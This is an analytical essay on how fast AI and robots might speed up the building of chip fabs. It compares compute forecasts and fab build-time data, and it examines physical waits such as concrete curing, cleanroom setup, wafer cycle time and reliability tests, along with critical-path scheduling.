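This may also explain why AI compute has grown faster than *GATE*'s formula would suggest. At the default settings, growth of 2.25 times a year would raise the price of compute to about 12 times its base level. AI compute is already growing by around 2.2 times a year, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, but buyers have not faced price rises on that scale. Davidson also suspected that the AI chip market was growing by displacing other chips. If so, recent growth is a poor guide to how fast the industry can add fabs.

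*AI 2027*'s figures also don't test whether AI could build fabs faster. At the Arizona pace, a fab approved in March 2025 would reach volume output around the start of 2030, two years after the forecast ends.

Forecasts for later years depend more on fabs and tools. In 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that global AI compute would draw 435 gigawatts of power by 2030. Europe 2031 reports that the group's forthcoming work forecasts slower growth, and it puts the total at about 370 gigawatts by 2031, up from about 30 at the start of 2026. In this forecast, growth slows to 1.25 times per year by 2031, mainly because of limits on EUV lithography. Davidson happened to choose the same rate for growth in chip numbers.

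The 370-gigawatt figure rests partly on the number of EUV scanners, which the *Compute Forecast* assumes will be about 700 by 2031, based on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel. If half their capacity went to AI, they could make enough chips between 2026 and 2031 to draw 390 to 430 gigawatts. Finishing fab buildings sooner would not raise this total unless ASML also delivered more scanners or chipmakers got more out of each one.

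A shortage of skilled people would be easier for AI to relieve. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that such a shortage makes it unlikely that manufacturing growth alone will provide more than 10^36 operations in total by 2034. That total is roughly 300,000 times the number of operations that the 100 million H100-equivalents in *AI 2027* would perform in a year, which is about 3 × 10^30.

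*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) sets out the course the AI Futures Project recommends, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. A decade is long enough to build two successive rounds of fabs even at the Arizona pace, while the years from 2026 to 2030 are too short for one. The slower schedule is a political choice, so it does not predict how fast robots could build fabs without restrictions.

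The group accepts that power, fabs, tools, memory and packaging all limit growth, but does not think these limits are tight enough to prevent the growth it forecasts. It also expects that companies close to automating AI research would probably be close to having robots that can build and run fabs. This assumes that progress in robotics closely follows progress in software. Even if that assumption is right, we would still not know how long those robots would take to build a fab.

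The table below compares how the models and forecasts treat the delay.

| Model or forecast | How the delay enters | Value | Can AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Extra cost for adding compute quickly | Timescale of 2 years, exponent of 4 | No, unless the user changes the settings |
| *Takeoff speeds report*, number of chips | Growth rate of chip production | 22% a year (10–40%) | Yes, significantly once AI automates about 45% of cognitive tasks |
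| *Takeoff speeds report*, new designs | Delay between design and release | 1 year (0–2.5) | No, the user sets it |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Average delay on all investment | Probably a few years | No |
| AI 2027 | Growth rates in the chip supply chain | 2.25 times a year in total | Too late to matter by the end of 2027 |
| Europe 2031 | Supply of EUV scanners | About 700 by 2031 | No, the forecast does not depend on AI progress |

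## How fast fabs are built now and how much of the schedule is slack

Most of the models above are based on how long companies take to build fabs today. Part of that time is slack, meaning time that better organisation could save without new physics or technology. Builders lose time waiting for permits or financing, and a site that runs a single shift is idle at night. Managers also delay decisions, have disputes with contractors, or slow projects because too few customers have placed orders.

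AI could recover only some of this lost time. A superhuman planner would not make decisions late, but it would still have to wait for a county board's scheduled meetings. An AI boom might end weak demand without better planning, but for now weak demand can still hold back a technically advanced project. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, had an EUV scanner running and a 2 nm prototype by July 2026 but no customer committed to buying in volume.

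### Build times for 635 fabs

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) used an industry database, World Fab Forecast, to measure how long companies took to build 635 fabs on new sites between 1990 and 2020. Worldwide, the average time from the start of construction to the start of production was 682 days, or about 22 months.

| Region | Average days | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 19 |
| South Korea | 620 | 20 |
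| Taiwan | 654 | 21 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | 23 |
| China | 701 | 23 |
| Americas | 736 | 24 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 26 |

The same physical limits apply everywhere, so differences in build time between regions give a first estimate of slack. On average, fabs in Japan took five months less than fabs in the Americas and six and a half months less than those in Southeast Asia. But the regions also built different kinds of fab. Among fabs that could start at least 100,000 wafers a month, none of which were in the US, average build times ranged only from 655 days in China to 731 in Taiwan, a difference of two and a half months.

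The average US fab took 665 days to build in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s. Taiwan's average rose only from 610 to 642 days over the same period, so by the 2010s a US fab took nine months longer than a Taiwanese one. Fabs became more complex in both places, so complexity is a poor explanation for the difference. Lack of practice may be a better one, since the US built 55 fabs in the 1990s and only 22 in the 2010s. China went from 14 fabs to 95 over the same period, and its average build time fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s.

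VerWey puts part of the blame on US permits. This is hard to test with his data, which leave out the time before construction starts, when companies obtain many of their permits. He says air-quality permits alone can take 12–18 months for some large projects. Permits can also cause delays later, when a fab changes its equipment or processes. Intel's fab in Aloha, Oregon, had a flexible air permit that let it make 150–200 such changes without seeking separate approvals. VerWey reports that this saved "hundreds of business days", though these were probably spread over many changes and would not all have delayed production.

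The averages are a weak guide to leading-edge fabs. Most of the 635 fabs were not leading-edge, and the count stops when production starts, before the fab reaches full output. The sample also includes only fabs that were producing by December 2020. It leaves out abandoned projects and includes fabs begun in 2019 only if they started production quickly, so the true averages for the 2010s were probably longer.

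These limits also affect *GATE*, which takes its two-year adjustment timescale from VerWey's data. Some of the two years is slack that a well-organised boom might remove, but the figure leaves out early permits and most of the production ramp. The right value for a leading-edge fab could therefore be higher or lower than two years.

### A fast project and a slow one

TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, is a well-known example of fast construction. Crews started in April 2022 and worked around the clock. The plant opened in February 2024 and began volume production that December, 32 months after construction started. TSMC's first Arizona fab took 42 to 44 months to reach volume production.

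Round-the-clock work probably explains only part of that 10-to-12-month difference. The Kumamoto fab makes chips on much older nodes (12 nm to 28 nm), which do not need EUV scanners. It also took over a year longer than the average Japanese fab in VerWey's data. Modern fabs are larger, and the database may use the date of the first production wafers, while TSMC uses the start of volume output.

Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, shows how money and customers can delay a project. Samsung started building in 2022 and planned to begin production in 2024. According to TrendForce, the date slipped to 2025 because Samsung had not received US subsidies. TrendForce wrote that the fab was still under construction in April 2026, when Samsung reportedly suggested that Tesla could use more of its capacity.

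Strong demand can shorten schedules. TSMC moved the planned start of volume production at its second Arizona fab from 2028 to the second half of 2027 after American customers urged it to hurry, Focus Taiwan reports. In New York, the memory maker Micron poured the first concrete for a fab more than three months ahead of schedule, according to Obando's *Micron pours first concrete at $100B New York chip fab* (2026). Both cases suggest published schedules contain some margin, but neither fab has started production, so the time gained could still be lost.

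### Terafab as a test under way

Terafab, a chip complex that SpaceX and Tesla are building in Grimes County, Texas, will test how much time a determined newcomer can save. Elon Musk, who runs both companies, unveiled the project on 21 March 2026 (Bloomberg, *Musk's Terafab Fever Dream Exposes Reality of the AI Chip Crunch*, 2026). It is expected to use Intel's 14A process and to combine processors, memory and packaging on one site (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*).

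The first phase of SpaceX's Terafab will cost more than $16.8 billion, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026). That is less than a single leading-edge fab usually costs, and less than the estimate of about $55 billion in county documents in June, as reported in Texas Border Business' *SpaceX's Proposed $55 Billion Terafab Project Moves Forward in Texas*. A smaller first phase would be easier to finish on time.

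The project has moved quickly so far. The county approved a tax abatement on 3 June, less than 11 weeks after the unveiling. SpaceX had compared sites in four states partly on how long permits would take, according to the Texas Comptroller's *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property* (2026). By 3 December the companies had broken ground and filed construction permits, according to Graves's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (2026). Work may have started as early as October, since Obando's *$17B Tesla manufacturing plant led October’s construction starts rebound* (2026) describes a project of about the same size that started that month.

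Groundbreaking therefore came at most eight and a half months after the unveiling, whereas design and permits take at least 14 months in Exyte's typical US project. The real saving may be smaller, because planning probably began before the unveiling and builders can start clearing a site long before the design is complete.

Musk wants Terafab to reach volume production by the third quarter of 2028. He called the schedule "very aggressive" and put "big error bars" on it, according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). The schedule allows about two years from groundbreaking, roughly half the time TSMC needed for its first Arizona fab. By the estimate of TSMC's C.C. Wei, construction would not finish before late 2028, after Musk's target date, and production would still have to ramp up.

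Wei has a reason to sound discouraging, since a successful Terafab would take business away from TSMC. Culpium's *TSMC to Musk* (2026), an opinion piece in a chip-industry newsletter, raises the possibility that he is trying to make Musk doubt the plan. But the schedule also looks very tight by independent estimates.

Terafab's first EUV scanner should arrive in mid-2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV tool from ASML*. It is expected to go to a separate research fab near Austin, where Tesla broke ground in April 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects that building to take 15 months and tool installation another six. The scanner could therefore sit idle for months, and the first experimental wafers would start in early 2028 at the earliest.

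The team would then have less than a year to learn the process and bring it to volume production at another site. TSMC needed six to eight months to go from trial wafers to volume production in Arizona, even though it already knew the process.

The tax application also points to a late rush to install equipment. It estimates the taxable value of the first phase in one of the two school districts at $109 million in 2027, $2.6 billion in 2028 and $6.6 billion in 2029. Texas generally values property as of 1 January, so these figures suggest that much of the equipment would arrive during 2028. Crews would have to install and qualify it in the same year that the fab is supposed to reach volume output.

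Musk says ASML and other suppliers have agreed to speed up deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. Getting machines sooner helps Terafab but does not shorten build times across the industry if another chipmaker has to wait longer. ASML could avoid that delay by making more machines, and its plans for 2027 and 2028 already allow for Terafab's demand, according to Reuters' *ASML financial guidance includes Terafab plans, CFO says*.

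The dates have also moved repeatedly. In April, TrendForce cited a report that Musk was aiming to start production around 2029. By August, the plan was for first chips from Grimes County in late 2027, according to Peddie. These targets may describe different milestones. "Volume production" is also vague. The complex is due to reach its full scale of one million wafers a month only after 2032, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*, so Musk could use the term for a much smaller output in 2028.

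If Terafab produces leading-edge chips in quantity by late 2028, it will show that people can build a US fab in about half the time TSMC took in Arizona. Missing that date would be harder to interpret, because neither SpaceX nor Tesla has run a leading-edge fab before.

### How many months organisation can save

Based on the available comparisons, better organisation would save about 5 to 11 months after construction starts. The low figure is the difference between Japan and the Americas in VerWey's data, and the high figure is the difference between Taiwan and the US in Exyte's construction times. Adding Exyte's eight-month gap in design and permits raises the high figure to 19 months, half of the US schedule.

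A US project might make these savings by matching the best practice elsewhere. Builders in Taiwan and Japan have already made most of them, so they have less to gain from better organisation. Some of the difference may come from the size of the fabs or the skill of the crews rather than from slack. None of the figures covers the ramp to full production.

VerWey's averages are also little help in estimating how far AI and robots could beat the human record, the shortest time in which people have ever built a comparable fab. The averages don't identify that record, and some fabs must have been built faster than the Japanese average of 584 days. Even if we knew the record, it would only prove that a fab can be built that quickly by crews who rely on human hands and whatever tools suppliers can deliver. Without those limits, the shortest possible time might be far below the record or only slightly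 below it, depending on how long the physical steps take.

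## Waiting times set by physics and chemistry

Some steps in building and starting a fab are mostly waiting. Concrete hardens, cleanrooms settle, wafers queue for machines, and finished chips sit in ovens for aging tests. People who doubt that AI could build a fab in months often point to these waits.

Some waits in a fab project are conventions, which people could agree to shorten. Others are minimum times for today's methods, which new materials or machines could lower. Very little of the project's time is a true time floor, meaning a minimum that would hold for any method that gave the same result.

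### Concrete

Concrete hardens because cement reacts with water. The reaction is fast at first, slows after about a month and can continue for years. Engineers normally test the concrete's strength at 28 days. The National Precast Concrete Association, a US trade group, calls that age arbitrary and estimates that concrete has 75% of its 28-day strength after a week. The group's members sell concrete that hardens early, but the American Concrete Institute (ACI) building code also allows other test ages. It requires 28-day results only where the construction documents do not specify another age.

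Builders rarely stop work for 28 days. According to Giatec's *Understanding Early-Age Strength of Concrete*, they remove moulds and props, and put loads on a slab, as soon as the concrete is strong enough for each job. Because concrete hardens faster when it is warmer, they can estimate its strength better from its temperature record than from its age. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Measuring Early-Age Compressive Strength and Projecting Later-Age Strength* (2007) explains how to project later strength from such a record and an early test. TxDOT's *Job Control Testing*, a Texas guide for road concrete, allows tests at four days instead of the usual seven but warns that they may be less reliable.

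Builders can also shorten the hardening itself:

- **Faster mixes.** Some reach 5,000 pounds per square inch, a typical 28-day requirement, within 24 hours, though they cost more. Road crews use special fast-setting cements that can carry traffic within hours. A mix can also be slower than usual. Concrete in which slag replaces half the cement is weaker at first but gains another 10–20% in strength between day 28 and day 56, according to Engineers Ireland's *Assessing concrete strength and the use of temperature matched curing*.
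- **Heat.** Factories often warm concrete with steam. Above about 70°C, however, the concrete may expand and crack months later. Thick sections also heat themselves from within, and they can crack if the core gets much hotter than the surface.
- **Precast parts.** A factory can cast beams and floor panels while crews are still digging the foundations. Only the joints then have to harden on site.
- **Steel.** A bolted steel frame carries its load immediately.

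A fab's production floor has to be stiff and heavy as well as strong, because the most sensitive tools tolerate vibration of only about 3 micrometres per second. A light steel floor would usually shake too much, so most fabs put these tools on thick concrete. Stiffness is not a good reason to wait 28 days either. Engineers usually assume that stiffness rises with the square root of strength, so a floor with 75% of its final strength has about 87% of its final stiffness. Drying takes longer, because concrete shrinks and gives off moisture for months. This can open cracks or lift the floor's coating, although sealants and low-moisture mixes reduce the problem.

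Suppose a fab has four levels, like the one Intel describes, and the crew waits for each level's concrete to harden before starting the next. The waits would total 16 weeks at 28 days per level, or four days with a mix that is ready in a day. Construction now takes 13 to 24 months, so concrete hardening accounts for little of it.

### Cleanrooms and tools

Once crews have sealed a cleanroom, fans push its air through filters again and again. If the air mixes evenly and nothing adds new particles, the number of particles falls exponentially:

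n(t) = n₀·e^(−at)

Here n₀ is the starting number and a is the number of times per hour that the fans replace the room's air. At 300 air changes an hour, a plausible rate for a strict cleanroom, a hundredfold drop takes 4.6 ÷ 300 hours, or about 55 seconds.

Dust on surfaces and vapours from new materials therefore cause longer waits than cleaning the air does. Dust from construction clings to pipes and ducts and keeps coming loose until someone removes it. Fresh paint, sealant and plastic give off vapours, sometimes for weeks, that can spoil wafers. Builders could shorten both waits by assembling cleaner parts off site and letting materials release their vapours before installation.

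Air conditioning can bring the air to its target temperature and humidity within hours, but a half-metre concrete floor needs a few days to reach an even temperature. Waiting does not reduce vibration, so engineers have to run the pumps and fans, measure how much the floor moves and fix whatever is shaking it.

Each tool then has its own waits. Many tools process wafers in a vacuum. A pump removes most of the air within minutes, but water molecules stick to the chamber walls and come off slowly. At room temperature, the rate of release falls roughly in inverse proportion to time, so reaching a tenth of the rate takes ten times as long. Engineers bake the chamber to drive the water off, which can cut weeks of pumping to a day or two. They may also run dummy wafers until the coating on the chamber walls stops changing, a step called conditioning. Finally, they calibrate the tool by processing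 test wafers, measuring them and adjusting the settings.

A large tool takes much longer to set up than these steps suggest. Rapidus received its first EUV scanner in December 2024 and made its first test exposure in April 2025, according to Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025*. Much of those four months probably went on assembly and adjustment, since a scanner arrives in many pieces. Robots could do this work around the clock, and ASML could ship larger finished modules, so four months is at most the minimum for today's method.

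Endurance tests are harder to shorten. To see whether a tool drifts over two weeks of normal running, engineers have to run it for two weeks. But they can choose how much evidence they need before using the tool, and a company in a hurry could start production while the test continues.

### Wafer cycle time

The wafer cycle time matters more than any of these waits because a project repeats it many times. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (Van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as typical for a 2 nm process. In 2024, Rapidus executive Kazunari Ishimaru put the time for an advanced wafer at nearly six months. Rapidus markets itself as fast, so it benefits from making the usual figure look long.

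Engineers often measure cycle time in days per mask layer, meaning the time to print and process one patterned layer. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* reports an average of 1 to 1.5 days, with the best fabs at 0.8. Its forecast was 80 to 85 layers at 7 nm and perhaps 100 at 5 nm without EUV scanners, which can print in one pass patterns that take older scanners several. These figures date from the move to 7 nm, but they fit later figures reasonably well.

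Wafers spend most of their time in a fab queueing. *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning* (Tassel, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) tested scheduling methods on a simulated fab with 1,071 machines and at least 500 steps per product. The simulation includes breakdowns, maintenance and transport, but it does not represent a leading-edge fab. An ordinary lot, the group of wafers that travels through a fab together, needed 17.3 days of processing. Under a standard scheduling rule it took 70.8 days, so it spent about three-quarters of its time waiting.

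Even processing time includes some waiting, because a lot usually holds 25 wafers and none can leave a tool until all have finished. According to Semiconductor Engineering, a scanner may need only a minute per wafer but keep the lot for 45 minutes. *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ishimaru, 2024) cites a simulation in which single-wafer machines and smaller lots cut cycle time by up to 60%, but this approach needs a different kind of fab.

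**Little's law** connects the queue to the fab's output:

L = λ·W

Little's law is L = λW, where L is the average number of wafers in the fab, λ is the number that enter per day, and W is the average number of days each one stays. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) gives the example of a fab that starts 1,000 wafers a day and has 45,000 in process, so its average cycle time is 45,000 ÷ 1,000, or 45 days. The law is a mathematical theorem that holds for any stable system, regardless of the order in which machines process the wafers.

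A fab therefore cannot give every lot priority. If managers move some lots to the front of the queue while the number of wafers in process and the start rate stay the same, the other lots wait longer and the average cycle time does not change. To speed up every lot, the fab has to reduce the number of wafers in process relative to the start rate.

The simplest way to achieve this is to leave machines idle more often. In a basic queueing model with random arrivals and random processing times, a lot waits on average

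processing time × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of time the machine is busy. At 50% use, the wait equals the processing time. At 80% it is four times as long, and at 90% nine times. Chipmakers accept the queues because idle tools are expensive. A company that cared more about speed than cost could buy more tools than it needed, provided that suppliers could deliver them.

Better scheduling also shortens cycle times. A neural network that Tassel and colleagues trained to rank the lots cut the ordinary cycle time from 70.8 to 52.2 days. Samsung achieved a larger reduction in its real fabs. *SLIM*, a paper about the project, reports that new scheduling and inventory methods cut the time to make memory chips from more than 80 days to less than 30 between 1996 and 1999. This is strong evidence that cycle times can include a lot of avoidable delay, although fabs that already use such methods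 have less to gain.

### Priority lots

Chipmakers already process urgent wafers, called hot lots, ahead of others and sometimes keep tools idle for them. In the simulated fab, hot lots took about 27 days, of which 19.7 were processing. The neural network saved them less than half a day because they already spent little time queuing. Superhuman scheduling would therefore speed up ordinary production more than the urgent trial wafers that matter most when engineers are trying to raise yield.

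This speed is valuable because a fab can offer it to only a few lots. DIGITIMES reports that Chinese customers have offered TSMC a 40% premium for its fastest service. Zuhair, in *TSMC's Chip Demand Is So Gigantic That Customers Are Willing to Pay*, cites a JPMorgan analysis that puts the premium at up to 100%.

A new fab has few wafers to process at first, and an ASML manager told Semiconductor Engineering that a fab with very low utilisation can run close to its raw processing time. But a new fab may have only one working machine for some steps, so a breakdown stops every wafer that needs that machine. Cycle times are also usually longest when a process is new.

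Binder assumes that AI could cut the cycle from 90 days to 30. This is physically plausible, since processing took about a quarter of the ordinary cycle time in the simulated fab. But scheduling alone produced a much smaller cut in the simulation. To cut the cycle to a third for all its wafers, a fab would probably need more tools for the same output.

### Six learning cycles

Cycle time affects a new fab most through learning cycles. If a process has 80 mask layers and each takes 1.2 days, one cycle takes 96 days. If engineers need six cycles, and each depends on the results of the one before, the sequence takes 576 days, or about 19 months. Priority lots with half the cycle time would shorten it to about 9.5 months. Halving is a cautious assumption, since priority lots in the simulation took less than half as long as ordinary ones.

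| Assumption | One cycle | Six cycles in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lots, 80 layers at 1.2 days | 96 days | 19 months |
| Priority lots at half that time | 48 days | 9.5 months |
| Processing only, at the simulated fab's ratio | 23 days | 4.6 months |
| Rapidus's target for priority lots | 15 days | 3 months |

The six cycles are an illustration, and a new node could need many more. The table also leaves out the time to study the wafers and decide what to change, which AI could reduce to almost nothing. Changing a pattern requires a new mask, and mask makers surveyed at the time of the 7 nm transition expected one to take about 9.5 days. If every cycle needed a new mask, the masks would add almost two months. Newer mask writers have cut the time to draw the pattern, one part of this work, from 30 hours to 10.

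Running more wafers in each cycle gives engineers more information, but each wafer must still go through the steps in order. Engineers can split a lot and try different settings on each part, so a fab with ten times as many trial wafers can test far more combinations at once. It can also start a new lot every day and get results every day. But if a fix at step 50 causes a fault at step 350, nobody will see the fault until a wafer with the fix has gone through the next 300 steps.

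Engineers avoid part of this delay with short loops, in which they run only the steps they want to study and then test the wafer. According to dates in Converge Digest, Rapidus started its first lot on 16 June 2025 and by 10 July, 24 days later, had working transistors, which are only part of a finished chip.

Rapidus's later experience suggests that fast cycles are not enough. The company aims for 50 days per ordinary lot and 15 per priority lot. By November 2026 it was still having trouble making working SRAM, a type of memory chipmakers use to test new processes, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*. That was 17 months after its first lot, enough time for ten consecutive 50-day cycles. Either Rapidus has not reached its target speed or a new node takes more than ten cycles, at least for a company that has never developed one.

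Today's methods set the minimum processing time, and a machine that deposits films faster or a chip design with fewer layers would lower it. The number of cycles has no fixed minimum either, because simulation could replace some of the wafer runs if it became accurate enough.

### Reliability tests

A chip that works on its first day may still fail after two years. To find out sooner, engineers heat chips so that they age faster. A common test runs them at 125°C for 1,000 hours, or 42 days. The Arrhenius equation, which describes how chemical reactions speed up with temperature, gives the acceleration factor:

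AF = e^[(Eₐ ÷ k) × (1 ÷ T_use − 1 ÷ T_test)]

- **Eₐ** is the activation energy, which measures how strongly a particular kind of failure depends on heat. A common assumption is 0.7 electronvolts (eV).
- **k** is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin.
- **T_use** and **T_test** are the temperatures in kelvins.

For a chip that normally runs at 55°C (328 K) and a test at 125°C (398 K), the exponent is about 4.35 and the factor is about 78. A thousand hours of testing then represents 78,000 hours of use, or nearly nine years.

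By the same formula, a test at 150°C would take 300 hours, or about 12 days, and one at 175°C about four days. But heat can also cause failures that would never occur in normal use. The plastic around the chip may soften, or the metals in its connections may react with each other. Transistors also leak more current when hot, which can heat the chip further until it destroys itself. Engineers can't use these failures to estimate how long the chip would last at 55°C.

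The result also depends heavily on the activation energy. At 0.5 eV the factor falls to 22, so 1,000 hours represents only two and a half years. Some kinds of failure depend more on voltage than on heat, so engineers often raise the voltage too, within similar limits.

Testing more chips is only a partial substitute for testing them longer. If failures happen at random, testing 1,000 chips for 100 hours provides as much evidence as testing 100 chips for 1,000 hours. But if wear causes the failures, as when a layer of insulation breaks down after 500 hours at 125°C, a 100-hour test at that temperature will miss the problem however many chips it includes.

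The 1,000-hour duration is a convention, and some reliability tests run for a set number of cycles rather than hours. TSMC reported that one of its memory technologies passed a 100,000-cycle endurance qualification in 2025. At one millisecond per cycle, a single memory cell could complete that many in under two minutes. Engineers still have to rely on some model of how chips age, because proving directly that a chip lasts nine years would take nine years. AI might develop better models that justify shorter tests, but it would need data from chips that had actually aged to check them.

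A company can also begin production before the tests finish if it is willing to scrap the wafers when a chip fails. The time these waits add to a whole project therefore depends on which of them can overlap.

The table below compares the waits. It marks calculated values because nobody has necessarily achieved them in a fab.

| Wait | Present length | Shortest demonstrated | What sets it | Kind of limit |
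|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 28 days to the standard test, though work resumes earlier | 24 hours for some mixes | The reaction of cement with water | The test age is a convention, the hardening a floor of today's method |
| Cleanroom particles | Varies with dust and vapours left by construction | No fab figure; about 1 minute for the air alone (calculated) | Air flow, cleaning and materials | Floor of today's method |
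| Setting up an EUV scanner | About 4 months to first exposure at Rapidus | The same single case | Assembly, vacuum and calibration | Floor of today's method |
| Wafer cycle time | About 120 days at 2 nm | Under 30 days for 1990s memory chips; no full 2 nm figure | Processing and queueing | Processing is a floor of today's method, most queueing a choice about cost |
| Six learning cycles | 19 months (calculated) | None; 9.5 months with priority lots (calculated) | Cycle time and the need for earlier results | The order is a true floor, its length is not |
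| Reliability test | 42 days | None shorter for the same test; 12 days at 150°C (calculated) | How fast chips can age without new kinds of failure | The duration is a convention, the safe temperature a floor of today's method |

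## Parallel work, the critical path and a worked compressed schedule

A fab project has thousands of tasks, and crews work on many of them at once. A wait lengthens the project only if nothing else is holding it up for longer. For instance, concrete that hardens while suppliers are still building the tools doesn't delay the project. How much time AI could save therefore depends on which tasks hold up the rest.

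### The critical path

The critical path is the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another, and it determines how long the project takes. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, divides construction into three phases: shell, fit-out and tool installation. The example below uses these phases and adds two tasks that can run alongside them. The durations are only illustrative.

| Task | Months | Can start |
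|---|---|---|
| Build the shell | 10 | Immediately |
| Fit out the cleanroom | 8 | After the shell |
| Make and deliver the tools | 15 | Immediately |
| Install and qualify the tools | 6 | After fit-out and delivery |
| Hire and train technicians | 12 | Immediately |

The shell, fit-out and installation take 24 months in sequence. Delivery and installation take 21, and training takes 12. The project therefore takes 24 months, and the building work is on the critical path.

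Halving the training time saves nothing, because the technicians would already be ready 12 months early and would now be ready 18 months early. Halving the time to build the shell cuts the building work by five months, to 19, but shortens the whole schedule by only three, because delivering and installing the tools still takes 21 months. The tools are then on the critical path, so faster construction would not shorten the schedule further unless the tools arrived sooner.

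Contractors already plan this way. In *Closing The Loop*, the American builder JE Dunn describes working backward from the point where the first tool connects to the fab's utilities, so that the critical path runs through that connection. Austin Commercial (2026), another contractor, advises clients to order items with long delivery times early for the same reason.

The plan for Micron's first fab in New York shows how much overlap is normal. CHIPS for America's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY, Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2025), from the US government's chip-subsidy programme, lists these stages:

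| Stage | Months | Planned dates |
|---|---|---|
| Site preparation and excavation | 6 | November 2025 – May 2026 |
| Underground utilities | 6 | March – September 2026 |
| Foundations | 8 | August 2026 – April 2027 |
| Building | 18 | December 2026 – June 2028 |
| Final site work | 5 | April – September 2028 |

The stages add up to 43 months, but the plan takes 34 because each stage starts before the previous one ends. More overlap could shorten the plan further, but not below the 18 months the building takes.

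Micron later extended the planned construction period from about two and a half years to more than four, according to The Central New York Business Journal. Construction Dive reports that the county's chief executive blamed longer construction cycles and a shortage of labour. The building work itself may have slipped less, because the longer period probably includes installing the tools. Tom's Hardware (2025), in an account updated with Micron's help, reports that construction still ends in 2028 and the fab comes online around 2030.

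### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. The rest takes as long as before and soon accounts for most of the running time. The same arithmetic applies to a fab. If a project takes T months, F of them are fixed waits on the critical path, and AI makes everything else s times faster, the new length is

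F + (T − F) ÷ s

Suppose that 9 months of a 36-month project are fixed waits. If the other 27 months of work went ten times faster, the project would take 9 + 2.7, or 11.7 months. With unlimited speed, it would take 9 months. The table below shows how the total changes with the length of the fixed waits.

| Fixed waits in a 36-month project | Rest twice as fast | Rest ten times as fast | Unlimited speed |
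|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 19.5 months | 6.3 months | 3 months |
| 9 months | 22.5 months | 11.7 months | 9 months |
| 18 months | 27 months | 19.8 months | 18 months |

The share of the schedule that is fixed largely determines the estimate for a tenfold speedup but makes little difference for a modest one. Two people could therefore agree about what today's AI can do for a fab and still give estimates for superhuman AI that differ threefold, just because one of them counts more of the schedule as fixed.

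The formula's accuracy depends on the value of F, which should leave out any wait that is only a convention or that runs in parallel with something else. For example, a 42-day reliability test adds no time to the schedule if engineers are still raising the yield when it ends.

### Ways to overlap the work

**Prefabricated modules.** Besides precast concrete, contractors can make pipework, plant rooms and wall panels off site. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Building Smarter, Better Fabs*, Paul Fullam of the engineering firm Jacobs says off-site work used to account for 20–30% of labour hours and customers now want 50% or more. Moving work off site also relieves crowding when electricians, pipefitters and other trades all need the same space. Bullock, in *Modular MEP as the Blueprint for High-Tech Industrial Infrastructure*, writes that a fab site can have 5,000 or more workers at its peak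 and that removing a couple of hundred is "a big deal", though that is only about 4% of the crew and Bullock's company sells such modules.

Modules have to fit on a truck or ship, and designers have to settle the details earlier. A late change can turn a finished module into scrap.

**Round-the-clock robot crews.** Robots, like people, need space, which limits how many can work on a site at once, but they can work more hours. A person on a single shift works about 170 hours a month, while a month has 730. Eight thousand people, the top of the consultancy Deloitte's estimate for one fab, would work about 33 million hours in 24 months, which fits Exyte's figure of 30 to 40 million. The same number of robots, working at the same pace without breaks, would need 5.6 months.

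This is a best case. Robots need maintenance, tasks have to wait for one another, and many sites already run more than one shift. Neighbours may also object to the noise. Micron's environmental review modelled noise from the site at 25 nearby locations.

Crews can build a fab in sections, installing tools in one finished bay while they build the next. Fully equipping a fab takes 12 to 24 months, but Micron planned to equip part of its first New York fab in three quarters and start operating with that part, Tom's Hardware reports. Later bays would add output without delaying the first wafers.

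But construction makes dust and vibration. Gendreau and Amick's *Micro-Vibration and Noise Design* treats vibration as a contaminant because it can reduce a fab's yield and blur the patterns its tools print. Vibro-Acoustic Consultants, a firm that monitors vibration, warns that fast construction often conflicts with protecting high-yield production nearby.

*Dynamics of Civil Structures, Volume 2* describes a hospital test that illustrates how easily vibration spreads. Researchers had an excavator strike the car park pavement about 100 times, and the vibration exceeded the limits for every sensitive area they measured, including the MRI and CT rooms. However, some of the hospital's wings date from 1929, and a modern fab has much better isolation.

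Careful crews can work inside a running fab. JE Dunn reports that it upgraded one fab's power, cooling and waste systems and built new cleanroom space there without interrupting production, making many of the parts off site. Pile-driving next to an EUV scanner would be harder to manage, so it makes sense to finish the heavy work on the whole site before the first scanner arrives.

**Designing during construction.** Fab builders already routinely start construction before the design is finished. They release the drawings for the foundations first, then those for the shell, the interior and finally the utilities. Evann Smith of the builder Bechtel compared it to "flying a plane while you're building it". The drawback is that a change to the tools can force crews to move pipes they have just installed.

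AI may make this overlap less necessary. If it could finish a detailed design in days, builders would gain little by starting without one. They could also test the design in simulation before breaking ground, a step Blaschitz calls "virtual commissioning" in Semiconductor Digest. But a customer could still change its mind about which chips to make.

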